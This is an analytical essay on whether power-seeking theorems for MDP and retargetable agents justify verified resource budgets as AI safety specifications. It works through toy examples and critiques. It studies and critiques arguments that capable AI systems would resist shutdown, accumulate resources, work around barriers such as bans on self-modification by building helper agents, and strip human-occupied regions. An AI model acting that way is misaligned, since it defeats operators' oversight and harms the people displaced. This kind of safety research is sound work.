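# Do power-seeking theorems justify resource budgets as AI safety specifications?

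## Power-seeking, resource budgets and the argument that joins them

Power-seeking, in the study of AI safety, means behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Examples include accumulating money or computers and preventing operators from shutting the system down. Some researchers argue that capable AI systems will tend to behave this way for almost any goal their designers give them, and a few have supported this claim with theorems about simplified agents. A resource budget, or cap, requires that a system's use or holding of a named resource, such as computing power, money or energy, never exceed a stated amount. If power-seeking depends on resources, capping them seems a direct way to limit it. Whether the theorems justify such caps depends on exactly what they prove, which they state in the terms of sequential decision-making.

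### An agent with three choices

Suppose the agent is a program that processes documents, and on any given day it is in one of four states. In Small it runs on one rented server. In Installing, new machines are being added and no work gets done. In Large it runs on many servers, and in Off it does not run at all. From Small, the agent has three actions. It can work, which leaves it in Small the next day. It can buy computing power, which takes it to Installing and a day later to Large. Or it can comply with its operator's standing request to shut down, which takes it to Off. From Large it can keep working or comply. Off is a terminal state, meaning that the agent cannot leave it. Researchers often model shutdown as a terminal state.

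The states, the actions and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the example, every probability is 1. In a more realistic version, one purchase in twenty might fail and leave the agent in Small.

So far the agent has no goal. A reward function supplies one, as a list of numbers, one for each state. Suppose the numbers are 1 for Small, 0 for Installing, 3 for Large and 0 for Off, roughly the documents processed per day in thousands. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards over all future days, usually after shrinking the distant ones: a reward *n* days away counts for γⁿ of its face value, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and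 1. With γ = 0.9 and a start in Small, the totals are:

- always work: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10
- buy, then work: 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 3/(1 − 0.9) = 25.3
- comply with the shutdown request: 1

Buying is the optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does better for this reward function. The result depends on the agent's patience. An agent that works earns rewards worth γ/(1 − γ) from tomorrow onward, and one that buys earns 3γ²/(1 − γ), so buying is better exactly when γ is above one third.

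The best policy also depends on the goal. If Installing keeps a reward of 0, there are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 3 to Small, Large and Off, and each is a different goal. With γ at 0.9, the best policy for each goal is to go to the state with reward 3 and stay there. Complying with the shutdown request is therefore optimal for two of the six goals, and ignoring it is optimal for the other four. The theorems use a similar count to define "for most goals", which means that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states favour a claim as oppose it. (The theorems rearrange the rewards of every state, whereas the example holds one fixed to keep the list short.) The phrase does not indicate which goals a developer would be likely to choose.

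### Where the claim came from

The idea of power-seeking AI is older than the theorems about it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) retell the story in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, drawing on a standard AI textbook, the machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs faster. Its goal has nothing to do with the planet, but more computers would make a proof more likely.

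The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro generalized this story. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that even an AI system with a harmless goal needs careful design, using a chess-playing robot as his example. In a talk on the paper, whose transcript he posted a year later as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that such a robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a plan that ends in shutdown serves its goal badly. Space, time, free energy and matter also help with almost any goal, including chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use more money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about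 shutdown, while some very smart adults continued to dispute it loudly.

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro expected an intelligent system to treat any barrier between it and its goal as one more problem to solve. He was discussing bans on self-modification. A system under such a ban might, for example, build a second agent to carry out the computations that it could not carry out itself. His reasoning also bears on budgets, because a budget is a barrier too.

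Most later writers use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name and wording for the claim. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined instrumental convergence as the thesis that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these aims includes self-preservation and acquiring resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and pointed out that filing a tax return serves many human purposes, though nobody has a drive to do it. In the rest of this discussion, "incentive" therefore means a reason that follows from a goal and the facts of the situation.

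Bostrom also thought that modest goals offer little protection. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to check the count, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using extra resources sacrifices nothing the agent cares about, it has no reason to stop. He said, however, that gathering more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent without technology that makes it easy, and that rivals of similar strength complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understood.

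Sceptics replied that the worry projects human ambition onto machines. Others, whose views Benson-Tilsen and Soares collect, held that cooperation and trade are also convergent aims. Formal models offered a way to move beyond competing intuitions. The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which uses MDPs like the one above and defines POWER, a measure of how well an agent in a given state could do on average over a range of goals.

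### A budget as a safety specification

The word "specification" belongs to a different line of work, on AI systems that come with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper co-written by Omohundro, describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

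In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or bounds that number. If nobody knows the right probability distribution, the world model may return a set of them. For the document-processing agent, suppose the world model is the MDP, except that on any day the hosting company may also upgrade a customer by mistake, with an unknown probability of at most 0.1%. Suppose the specification is the probability that the agent stays on a single server for thirty days. This value is 0 for the policy "buy, then work" and at least 0.999³⁰, or about 0.97, for "always work". A verifier can certify that bound without knowing the true error rate. If the hosting company makes mistakes more often than the model allows, the true probability may be lower than the certified bound.

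Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing a good specification is hard. "Never cause harm" would need formal definitions of harm and of causation. The definition of harm they start from requires a utility for every outcome and a default level to compare it with, and people disagree about borderline cases anyway. A specification can instead use something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a strong optimiser may find the situations in which it doesn't.

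A budget avoids most of this. It is a number that can be checked against a meter, and nobody has to settle what people value to write "no more than 100 units". The world model also has less to cover, because it needs to include only the effects that bear on the specification, which for a budget are the effects that change the count. A cap also fits Dalrymple and colleagues' condition that a system be able to satisfy any specification completely, which is meant to relieve the pressure to optimise. Under a cap of 100, a system that uses 40 units and one that uses 90 comply equally well, and neither would satisfy the specification any better by using less.

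In one of their examples, an AI system allocates computing power among a data centre's customers, and its specification includes compliance with legal compute caps. They also list hardware that provably runs for a limited time, or that an operator can throttle remotely, among the useful things engineers could build without first solving the harder problems. Their scale of specifications runs from 0 (none) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want). A budget fits the description of Level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property that is fairly easy to express formally. The scale ranks approaches by how much safety each would give if it worked, so even a perfectly verified Level 3 specification would give less safety than the levels above it.

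### Two defences of a budget

A budget that merely stops a program from overspending needs no theory of power-seeking. The theorems come in when someone claims more for it, namely that an agent under a verified budget no longer has a reason to acquire power. This is the incentive argument:

1. For most goals, the best policy keeps options open.
2. Acquiring resources is how an agent keeps its options open.
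3. A cap on resources removes those options.
4. Real AI systems act enough like optimal agents for the first three premises to matter.

Therefore a verified budget removes the incentive to seek power.

The conclusion would be valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more direct route, which is to specify that the AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, but they note that such specifications have their own difficulties. The incentive argument offers a similar benefit and requires only that resource use be metered.

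The argument's premises are different kinds of claims and need different support. The first is mathematical, and Turner and colleagues proved versions of it for environments with certain symmetries. They also proved a related result that, for most goals, an agent maximising its long-run average reward avoids any given terminal state, including shutdown.

The second premise links options to resources, and the small example shows why this is a separate step. Four of the six goals favoured ignoring the shutdown request, but only two of those four favoured buying more servers; the other two were best served by staying in Small. Omohundro and Bostrom give informal reasons for the premise, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares add a formal one: in their model, resources only enlarge the set of things an agent can do, so having more of them never hurts. Turner and colleagues present resource accumulation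 as a conjecture extrapolated from their results.

The third premise concerns the cap itself. A limit of one server closes the route through Installing to Large, so the agent whose goal made buying worth 25.3 is left with steady work worth 10. The intuition behind the argument is that a purchase the agent cannot make is no longer worth planning for. How far this holds depends on what the cap counts and whether it limits use or possession.

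The fourth premise is about trained systems, and no theorem about ideal agents can establish it. Turner and colleagues say that their results cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, and that in complicated environments even learned policies of superhuman skill are rarely optimal. They still expect the main conclusions to generalise.

In this argument, a verifier can certify only that the cap holds in the world model. The further conclusion that the agent has no reason to seek power rests on the premises.

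The other defence, the capacity argument, applies whatever the agent's goal. If causing some harm would take more computing power or money than the budget allows, a system that cannot exceed its budget cannot cause that harm, even if it would choose to. The same reasoning applies to another of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which protects people equally well whether its user is careless or malicious. In the document-processing example, an agent held to one server has the same computing power under all six goals, including the two for which Large would have been best.

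The capacity argument therefore doesn't need premises 1, 2 and 4, which hold that most goals favour open options, that resources are the way to keep them open, and that trained systems resemble optimal agents. It keeps a version of premise 3, since the cap has to bind in the real world as well as in the model, and adds the premise that the harms require more resources than the budget allows. Evidence that trained systems behave quite unlike optimal agents would break the incentive argument, which depends on premise 4, but leave the capacity argument intact. A way around the cap would weaken both arguments.

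## What the theorems about keeping options open prove

The first premise of the incentive argument rests on the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later power-seeking theorems build on their model. Each theorem depends on precise definitions of "options", "power" and "most".

### Options as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues begin with an MDP that has no reward function. It fixes what the agent can do and leaves open what the agent wants. They then describe each policy by where it takes the agent. For a given starting state, a policy's visit distribution lists how many days the agent will spend in each state, with a day *t* days from now counting as γᵗ of a day. With γ = 0.9, the document-processing agent has four visit distributions from Small:

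| Policy | Small | Installing | Large | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work every day | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| buy, then work | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| buy, then comply on reaching Large | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| comply at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Every row adds up to 10 because the agent is in exactly one state each day. A policy's total is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward for that state. With rewards of 1, 0, 3 and 0, "buy, then work" comes to 1 + 24.3, the same 25.3 as before. The optimal policy is the one with the highest total.

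These rows are the agent's options in the formal sense. Off has one option, to remain there. Large has two, to keep working or to shut down. Some options are never the unique best choice for any goal. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states, alternating between them earns something between the two rewards, so staying in one of them is always at least as good. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated, and their theorems can mostly ignore them.

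### How POWER is calculated

One way to measure how useful a state is would be to take the total reward that an optimal policy earns from there and average it over many goals. Turner and colleagues found two faults in this measure. The total includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it can no longer influence. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Their definition corrects both:

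POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a reward function, *V*\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for *R* earns from state *s*, and the average runs over some chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes today's reward. The discount weights on later days add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front rescales them to add up to 1. POWER is therefore an average daily reward from tomorrow onward for an agent that pursues each goal perfectly.

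Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In Off, the agent collects the same reward every day, so the average over goals is 1/2. In Large, it can stay or move to Off, whichever has the higher reward, and the better of the two rewards averages 2/3. In Small, a very patient agent (with γ close to 1) can settle in any of three places, which gives a POWER of 3/4.

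Buying servers takes that patient agent to Installing, where its POWER is only 2/3, because nothing leads back to Small. The purchase therefore lowers the agent's POWER, although it was the best choice for the goal that put a reward of 3 on Large. POWER depends on which outcomes the agent can still reach, and it contains no term for machines. If the agent could also return the servers, the difference in POWER would vanish. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis, proves that at γ = 1 a state has at least as much POWER as any state the agent can reach from it with certainty, so two states have equal POWER if the agent can move from either to the other with certainty.

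The same calculation works for any number of options. If a state leads in one step to any of *n* terminal states, again with independent uniform rewards, the agent goes to the one with the highest reward and stays there. The POWER of the starting state is therefore the average of the highest of *n* random numbers. One more random number of the same kind would be equally likely to hold any rank among the *n* + 1, so it would fall below the highest of the others with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). A uniform random number between 0 and 1 falls below a given value in that range with probability equal to that value, so the average highest number is also *n*/(*n* + 1).

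| Terminal states within reach | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, rare rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

An agent can lose most of its options with only a small fall in POWER. With uniform rewards, going from ninety-nine options to nine lowers POWER only from 0.99 to 0.90. Turner shows that when rewards are independent and follow the same distribution, POWER is at least the average reward and at most the average of the largest of n draws, where n is the number of states. For uniform rewards, this puts every state's POWER between 1/2 and 1, so a switched-off agent has more than half the POWER of any other agent in any environment.

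The compression comes from using uniform rewards, under which nine random outcomes include a satisfactory one for nearly every goal. The last column of the table assumes more demanding goals, where each state has a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. POWER is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and losing the same ninety options cuts it from 0.63 to 0.09. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the distribution. If the only goal is to be in the terminal state, even that state has maximum POWER. A claim that one state has more POWER than another therefore needs either a particular distribution of goals or some way of generalising over all of them.

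### "Most" as a vote among rearrangements

Turner and colleagues generalise the count behind "for most goals" to any distribution of reward functions, which may consist of a single one. They call the set of a distribution's rearrangements its orbit. A claim holds for most goals if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements support it as support its opposite, leaving out ties.

The original rewards for Small, Installing, Large and Off are 1, 0, 3 and 0. If the reward for Installing can change as well, there are twelve distinct rearrangements. With γ = 0.9, working every day is optimal for four of them, buying for five, and complying at once for three. Ignoring the shutdown request is therefore optimal for nine of the twelve. In one of those nine, Installing has a reward of 3 and Off a reward of 1, so the best policy is to buy servers, collect one day's reward for the installation, and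 then shut down.

A tie also satisfies the definition, so each theorem adds a condition under which the opposite claim does not hold for most distributions. When that condition is met, at least one orbit has a strict majority. The majorities also don't necessarily combine. Turner and colleagues note that most distributions can rank state A below state B, and most can rank B below C, without most of them ranking A below B below C, because the two majorities may consist of different goals.

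### Theorems for any discount rate

The theorems' conditions use the idea of a copy. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of certain pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. For instance, swapping Large and Off turns "remain in Off" into "remain in Large", so the options at Large contain a copy of the options at Off.

By Proposition 6.6, if the options at state *s* contain a copy of the non-dominated options at state *s′*, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s′* for most distributions of goals, at every discount rate. If *s* also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse does not hold at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Large meets both conditions relative to Off because an agent in Large can also shut down later.

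Proposition 6.9 concerns the choice between two actions, *a* and *a′*, in the same state. Suppose that the options after taking *a* contain a copy of the options after taking *a′*. Two conclusions follow for most distributions, each with its own proviso:

- Action *a* leads to at least as much POWER as *a′*, provided that the agent cannot return to its starting state after taking *a′*.
- Action *a* is at least as likely to be optimal as *a′*, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them.

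To see how the proof works, suppose that installation takes no time and buying leads directly to Large. Exchanging Large and Off now turns "comply" into "buy, then stay in Large", and both provisos hold. If complying is better than buying for some goal, such as a reward of 3 for Off, 1 for Small and 0 for Large, then exchanging the rewards of Large and Off produces a goal for which buying is better. A second exchange restores the original goal, so two different goals never produce the same one. Buying must therefore be better for at least as many goals as complying is. The proof can cover infinitely many goals at once because it doesn't require computing an optimal policy.

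In this simplified version the vote is tied, with two of the six goals listed earlier on each side. Buying would win in some orbits if Large led to one more place where the agent could settle.

Thorstad illustrates the same exchange with the case study that Turner and colleagues use. An agent can shut down, go left into a room with two useful states, or go right into another such room. It can stay in either state on the right, but it must move on from one of the left-hand states after each visit. Shutting down is best if it has a reward of 3, the useful states on the left have 2 each, and those on the right have 1 each. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of a state on the right makes going right best, and swapping it with that of a state on the left makes going left best. So at least two rearrangements of this goal favour not shutting down.

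Now restore the day of installation. Complying puts the agent in its final state tomorrow, but buying takes a day longer, so no exchange of labels turns one into the other. This is more than a gap in the proof. Consider a goal that amounts to avoiding one bad place, with a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in the other three. It has four rearrangements:

- If Off is the bad place, buying is optimal and complying is not.
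- If Small is the bad place, both are optimal.
- If Installing is the bad place, complying is optimal and buying is not.
- If Large is the bad place, complying is again optimal and buying is not.

The one-day delay reverses the result, and complying now wins by two votes to one at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The conclusion of Proposition 6.9 is therefore false for this comparison. Turner and colleagues themselves describe the symmetries that Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 require as hard to satisfy.

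When the symmetries do hold, the behaviour they favour can be harmless. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase at once would strictly reduce what the robot can do later, so Proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid doing so.

### Theorems for agents that maximise average reward

Their broader results concern agents with γ = 1, which maximise long-run average reward. A delay makes no difference to such an agent, because one day's reward has no effect on an infinite average. Only the share of time it eventually spends in each state matters, and Turner and colleagues call these shares a recurrent state distribution. Starting from Small, the document-processing agent has three: all of its time in Small, all in Large or all in Off. Installing appears in none of them because the agent passes through it only once.

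Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one and no other non-dominated long-run outcome shares a state with either set. For most distributions of goals, an average-reward agent is then at least as likely to have an optimal outcome in the larger set as in the smaller. If the larger set also has a non-dominated outcome outside the copy, the reverse does not hold. Turner and colleagues think many AI research environments meet these conditions because they consist of similar parts. For example, a robot that can move freely among three similar rooms has three matching sets of long-run outcomes, one for each room.

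Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single resting place, a state where the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least two resting places, then for most distributions it is at least as likely to do best somewhere else as by staying in any given one of them. With a third resting place, the reverse does not hold. Off has the highest reward of the three resting places in four of the twelve rearrangements above, and one of the others has it in the remaining eight.

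Large and Small are also each the best place to settle in four of the twelve cases. The corollary therefore gives as much reason to expect the agent not to settle in Large as not to settle in Off. Shutdown is special only because the agent cannot leave it. Turner and colleagues explain the difference with a robot that could stand idle in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that the robot tends not to stay there, but it may still cross that spot on its way elsewhere. An agent cannot pass through a terminal state, so if it tends not to stay in one, it must tend not to enter.

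They apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They treat each "game over" screen as a separate terminal state that shows the final position. If Pac-Man walks into a nearby ghost, he reaches one such screen, and if he escapes he can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death, including ones unrelated to the game's score. Pac-Man may still die later, on a different screen.

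These results hold exactly at γ = 1. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, an action that strictly increases POWER at γ = 1 also increases it when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding result for optimal behaviour to future work.

### Limits that Turner and colleagues state

The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, and they assume that the agent observes its state fully, which Turner and colleagues say is untrue of most real-world tasks. Theorem 6.13 also requires exact similarity, which irregular randomness can destroy. For example, the document-processing agent might be able to settle at either of two hosting sites, spending 1% of its time under repair at one and 1.1% at the other. No relabelling turns one pattern into the other, so the theorem does not cover this case, although so small a difference probably would not remove the tendency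 altogether. Turner and colleagues hope for later results on sets that are "almost similar".

The conditions are sufficient, so an environment that fails them may still have the tendency. But the theorems then leave many choices undecided, because often neither set of options contains a copy of the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues similarly that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options, so a tendency to seek power does not help predict what the agent will do. The paper still defends a qualified version of instrumental convergence, while noting that the existing theorems make substantial assumptions about the agent's situation.

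An action that leads to a state with more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Such figures can arise if an agent can go either straight to a crossroads that leads to two resting places, or first to an inn, where it can stay or continue to the crossroads. The inn has more POWER because it keeps all three resting places within reach. But for two goals out of three, the inn is not the best resting place, and stopping there delays the agent.

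Finally, the vote gives every rearrangement the same weight. Turner and colleagues mention in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others to become an agent's goal, and they add that designers usually try to specify a good one. This is Thorstad's main objection to applying the theorems to real agents. Turner and colleagues also say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking takes power away from others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

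### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

POWER assumes an agent that can find the best policy for any goal, which can give odd results. In another example from the appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper, an agent first goes left or right. Going left gives easy access to two terminal states. Going right gives access to three, but two of them each require finding one particular action among an astronomical number. Going right therefore has more POWER, but an agent that does not know the two actions can reliably reach more terminal states by going left. Turner and colleagues therefore also define POWER relative to the policies an agent can actually find. With uniform rewards, γ = 1 and a start before the fork, this measure is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that can reach the three easy terminal states, and 5/6 for one that can reach all five.

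The proofs require only that exchanging the rewards also exchanges the agent's choice, so they also cover many decision procedures that aren't optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) builds a more general theory on this property. The theory considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and picks an outcome with some probability. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if a single rearrangement turns every setting that makes *A* likelier into one that makes *B* likelier. The same pairing argument then shows that *B* is at least as likely as *A* for most settings.

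Turner and Tadepalli also settle whether more copies produce a stronger tendency, which the earlier paper left open. Suppose *n* different rearrangements each turn every setting that makes *A* more likely into a permitted setting that makes *B* more likely, and that no two of the resulting settings coincide. Then the settings that make *B* more likely outnumber those that make *A* more likely by at least *n* to one. With ninety-nine outcomes that require survival and one that does not, an optimal agent avoids shutdown for at least ninety-nine times as many goals as make shutdown best. If ninety of the outcomes that require survival disappear, the ratio is still at least nine to one.

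Turner and Tadepalli mainly illustrate this with a reduced version of *Pac-Man* that has three outcomes: immediate death, a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Turner and Tadepalli work out how four decision procedures choose. A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility and a minimiser the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with utility. A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes that are good enough, which here means a utility of at least 3.

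| Procedure | Fruit likelier | Death likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimiser | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The minimiser avoids death as often as the maximiser because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative. The satisficer avoids death for a different reason. It has no preference among acceptable outcomes, and more of those outcomes require Pac-Man to stay alive. Averaged over the six rearrangements, it picks a fruit two thirds of the time, the same as if it ignored utility and chose among the three outcomes at random. According to the paper's caption, all four procedures have a two-thirds majority, but the paper's figures for the satisficer show two wins and four ties.

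Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for these four procedures and several others, including an agent that takes the best of a few randomly drawn outcomes and a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the outcomes. A further theorem covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that remove the pressure to optimise once an outcome is good enough. The satisficer is already free of that pressure, and it still leans towards the larger set. The incentive argument can also use a weaker fourth premise, that real systems are retargetable rather than nearly optimal.

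The same theorem can predict opposite behaviour in the same situation, however, depending on whether the procedure can be retargeted over actions or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli's second example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that only one of them, climbing down a ladder, avoids immediate death. If rewards attach to the first move itself, the reward functions that favour one of the four fatal moves outnumber those that favour the ladder by at least four to one. If rewards attach to where the agent ends up, most reward functions favour the ladder, because a reward-maximising agent can reach more places if it survives. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, and also less useful in practice.

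Whether random behaviour favours staying alive also depends on what is chosen at random. A player who picks a random destination and travels there competently has to stay alive to reach most destinations, but one who presses buttons at random usually gets killed early.

Some procedures are not retargetable at all. DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing Atari games, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rearranging the rewards for collecting items could not make it leave. A more capable learner can explore a few more rooms. If it stays in the first room because the key there has a higher reward than a sword further on, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate from such cases that learning algorithms become more retargetable as they improve.

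A system can fall outside the theorem for reasons other than lack of ability. The paper's simplest example of a procedure that is not retargetable always makes the same choice, whatever its setting. Similarly, a document-processing program that refuses every purchase, whatever objective its operator enters, would not be retargetable toward buying servers. The theorem would give no reason to expect the program to buy them, though it could still apply to the program's other choices.

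## Whether keeping options open means acquiring resources

Money, machines and energy do not appear in the theorems about optimal and retargetable agents, so the theorems are relevant to a cap on these resources only if the second premise of the incentive argument is true, that an agent keeps its options open by acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues make the strong conjecture that when the discount rate is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment.

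A modeller could represent resources in an MDP by having each state record how many servers the agent has. The transitions the modeller chose would then determine whether having more servers gave the agent more options. In the document-processing example, having more servers gave the agent fewer options.

### Premise shifting

Thorstad calls this gap "premise shifting". He thinks Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence conflates the claim that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The first claim can be true when the second is false because an agent usually has several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and the rule of law. The argument that AI threatens humanity's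 survival depends on the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

Turner and colleagues most directly support the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad places this claim at a later step of the argument. It would explain why people could not easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to try. The conjecture about resources would give that reason, and Thorstad considers two ways to defend it.

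One defence is that agents take resources to widen their own options and to stop humans from closing them. Thorstad answers that an agent can value open options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Drawing on *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, he adds that disempowering humans might close options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. The other defence is that the theorems already show agents seeking power. But power in the theorems' sense is only a good position from which to pursue whatever goals the agent has, so an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales would seek it too.

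Defenders of resource budgets can best reply by accepting that the 2021 theorems do not cover resources and looking for support elsewhere. They need not show, as Thorstad requires, that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity, because a cap is supposed to remove the reason to acquire resources whether that reason is strong or weak. They do need a result in which agents acquire resources because resources open up options, and such a result was available before the 2021 theorems.

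### A model that contains resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state at every time step. The agent has a pool of resources. At each step it divides some of the pool among the regions, and what it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there. An action changes the region's state and returns a set of resources that may be larger or smaller than the set allocated. Unallocated resources stay in the pool. The agent can always halt, which requires no resources.

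A plan is a sequence of actions and allocations that ends with a halt in every region. Each region's final state has a score, and the plan's utility is the sum of these scores. The agent chooses the feasible plan with the highest utility.

"Resource" here means anything that lets an agent take actions it otherwise couldn't. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explicitly include technology, so a technique for turning one material into another is a resource if the agent cannot make the conversion without it. They also include the prerequisites for space travel, because without them the agent's actions have no effect in distant regions.

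Their results use a few more definitions:

- The agent is *indifferent* to a region if all the region's states have the same score. It then acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere.
- A *null action* returns nothing beyond what the agent put in.
- A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least what went into it, and at least one action returns something more.
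- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.
- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan does not need there.

If a feasible plan takes only null actions in a region where a compatible cheap lunch exists, then by Lemma 1 the agent can replace those null actions with the cheap lunch and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. If the agent is indifferent to the region, the new plan has the same utility.

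The proof goes through the plan one step at a time. The null actions in the old plan added nothing to the pool, and the cheap lunch borrows only idle resources and returns all of them at every step. So the agent always has at least as many resources as it had under the old plan, and it can still carry out every other action. The other regions end in the same states as before, and this region's state does not affect the total.

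Theorem 1 follows because the new plan is optimal if the original was, so at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. A free lunch is compatible with every plan, so when one is available, the conclusion holds whatever the agent wants elsewhere. The result is weak, however, because leaving the region alone may be equally good.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which an agent that is indifferent to a region must take resources from it. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without drawing anything from this one. If a compatible cheap lunch supplies the resources for a plan that achieves more than *u*, then every optimal plan takes something from the region. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference between the region's best and worst scores.

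Suppose the document-processing agent can file 10,000 documents with its own server, or 25,000 if it also uses a neighbour's idle machines. If it is indifferent to the neighbour, every optimal plan uses the machines. If it values the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the neighbour at 12,000 documents, every optimal plan still uses them, because the 15,000 documents gained are worth more. If it values that difference at 20,000, the theorem doesn't determine whether an optimal plan uses them.

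Benson-Tilsen and Soares also work through a toy universe whose regions are rows of *m* cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If it is indifferent to one region and the others contain at least *m* zeros, every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If it does care about the region, it still burns the 0s there or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one.

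They take the region to be the part of the universe that humans occupy. They think an agent with no preferences about humans would leave them alone only if stripping the region took more resources than it yielded. They find that implausible, since each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter. The agent would trade with people only as long as it gained more resources by trade than by force.

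### What the model leaves out

In the model, only the final state counts, so a plan that spends a century gathering resources is as good as one that reaches the same state tomorrow. The agent also knows the consequences of all its actions, including how any other agents in a region will respond. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems cannot literally maximise expected utility, and that their model is not suited to working out when a limited agent would begin to behave like the agent in the model.

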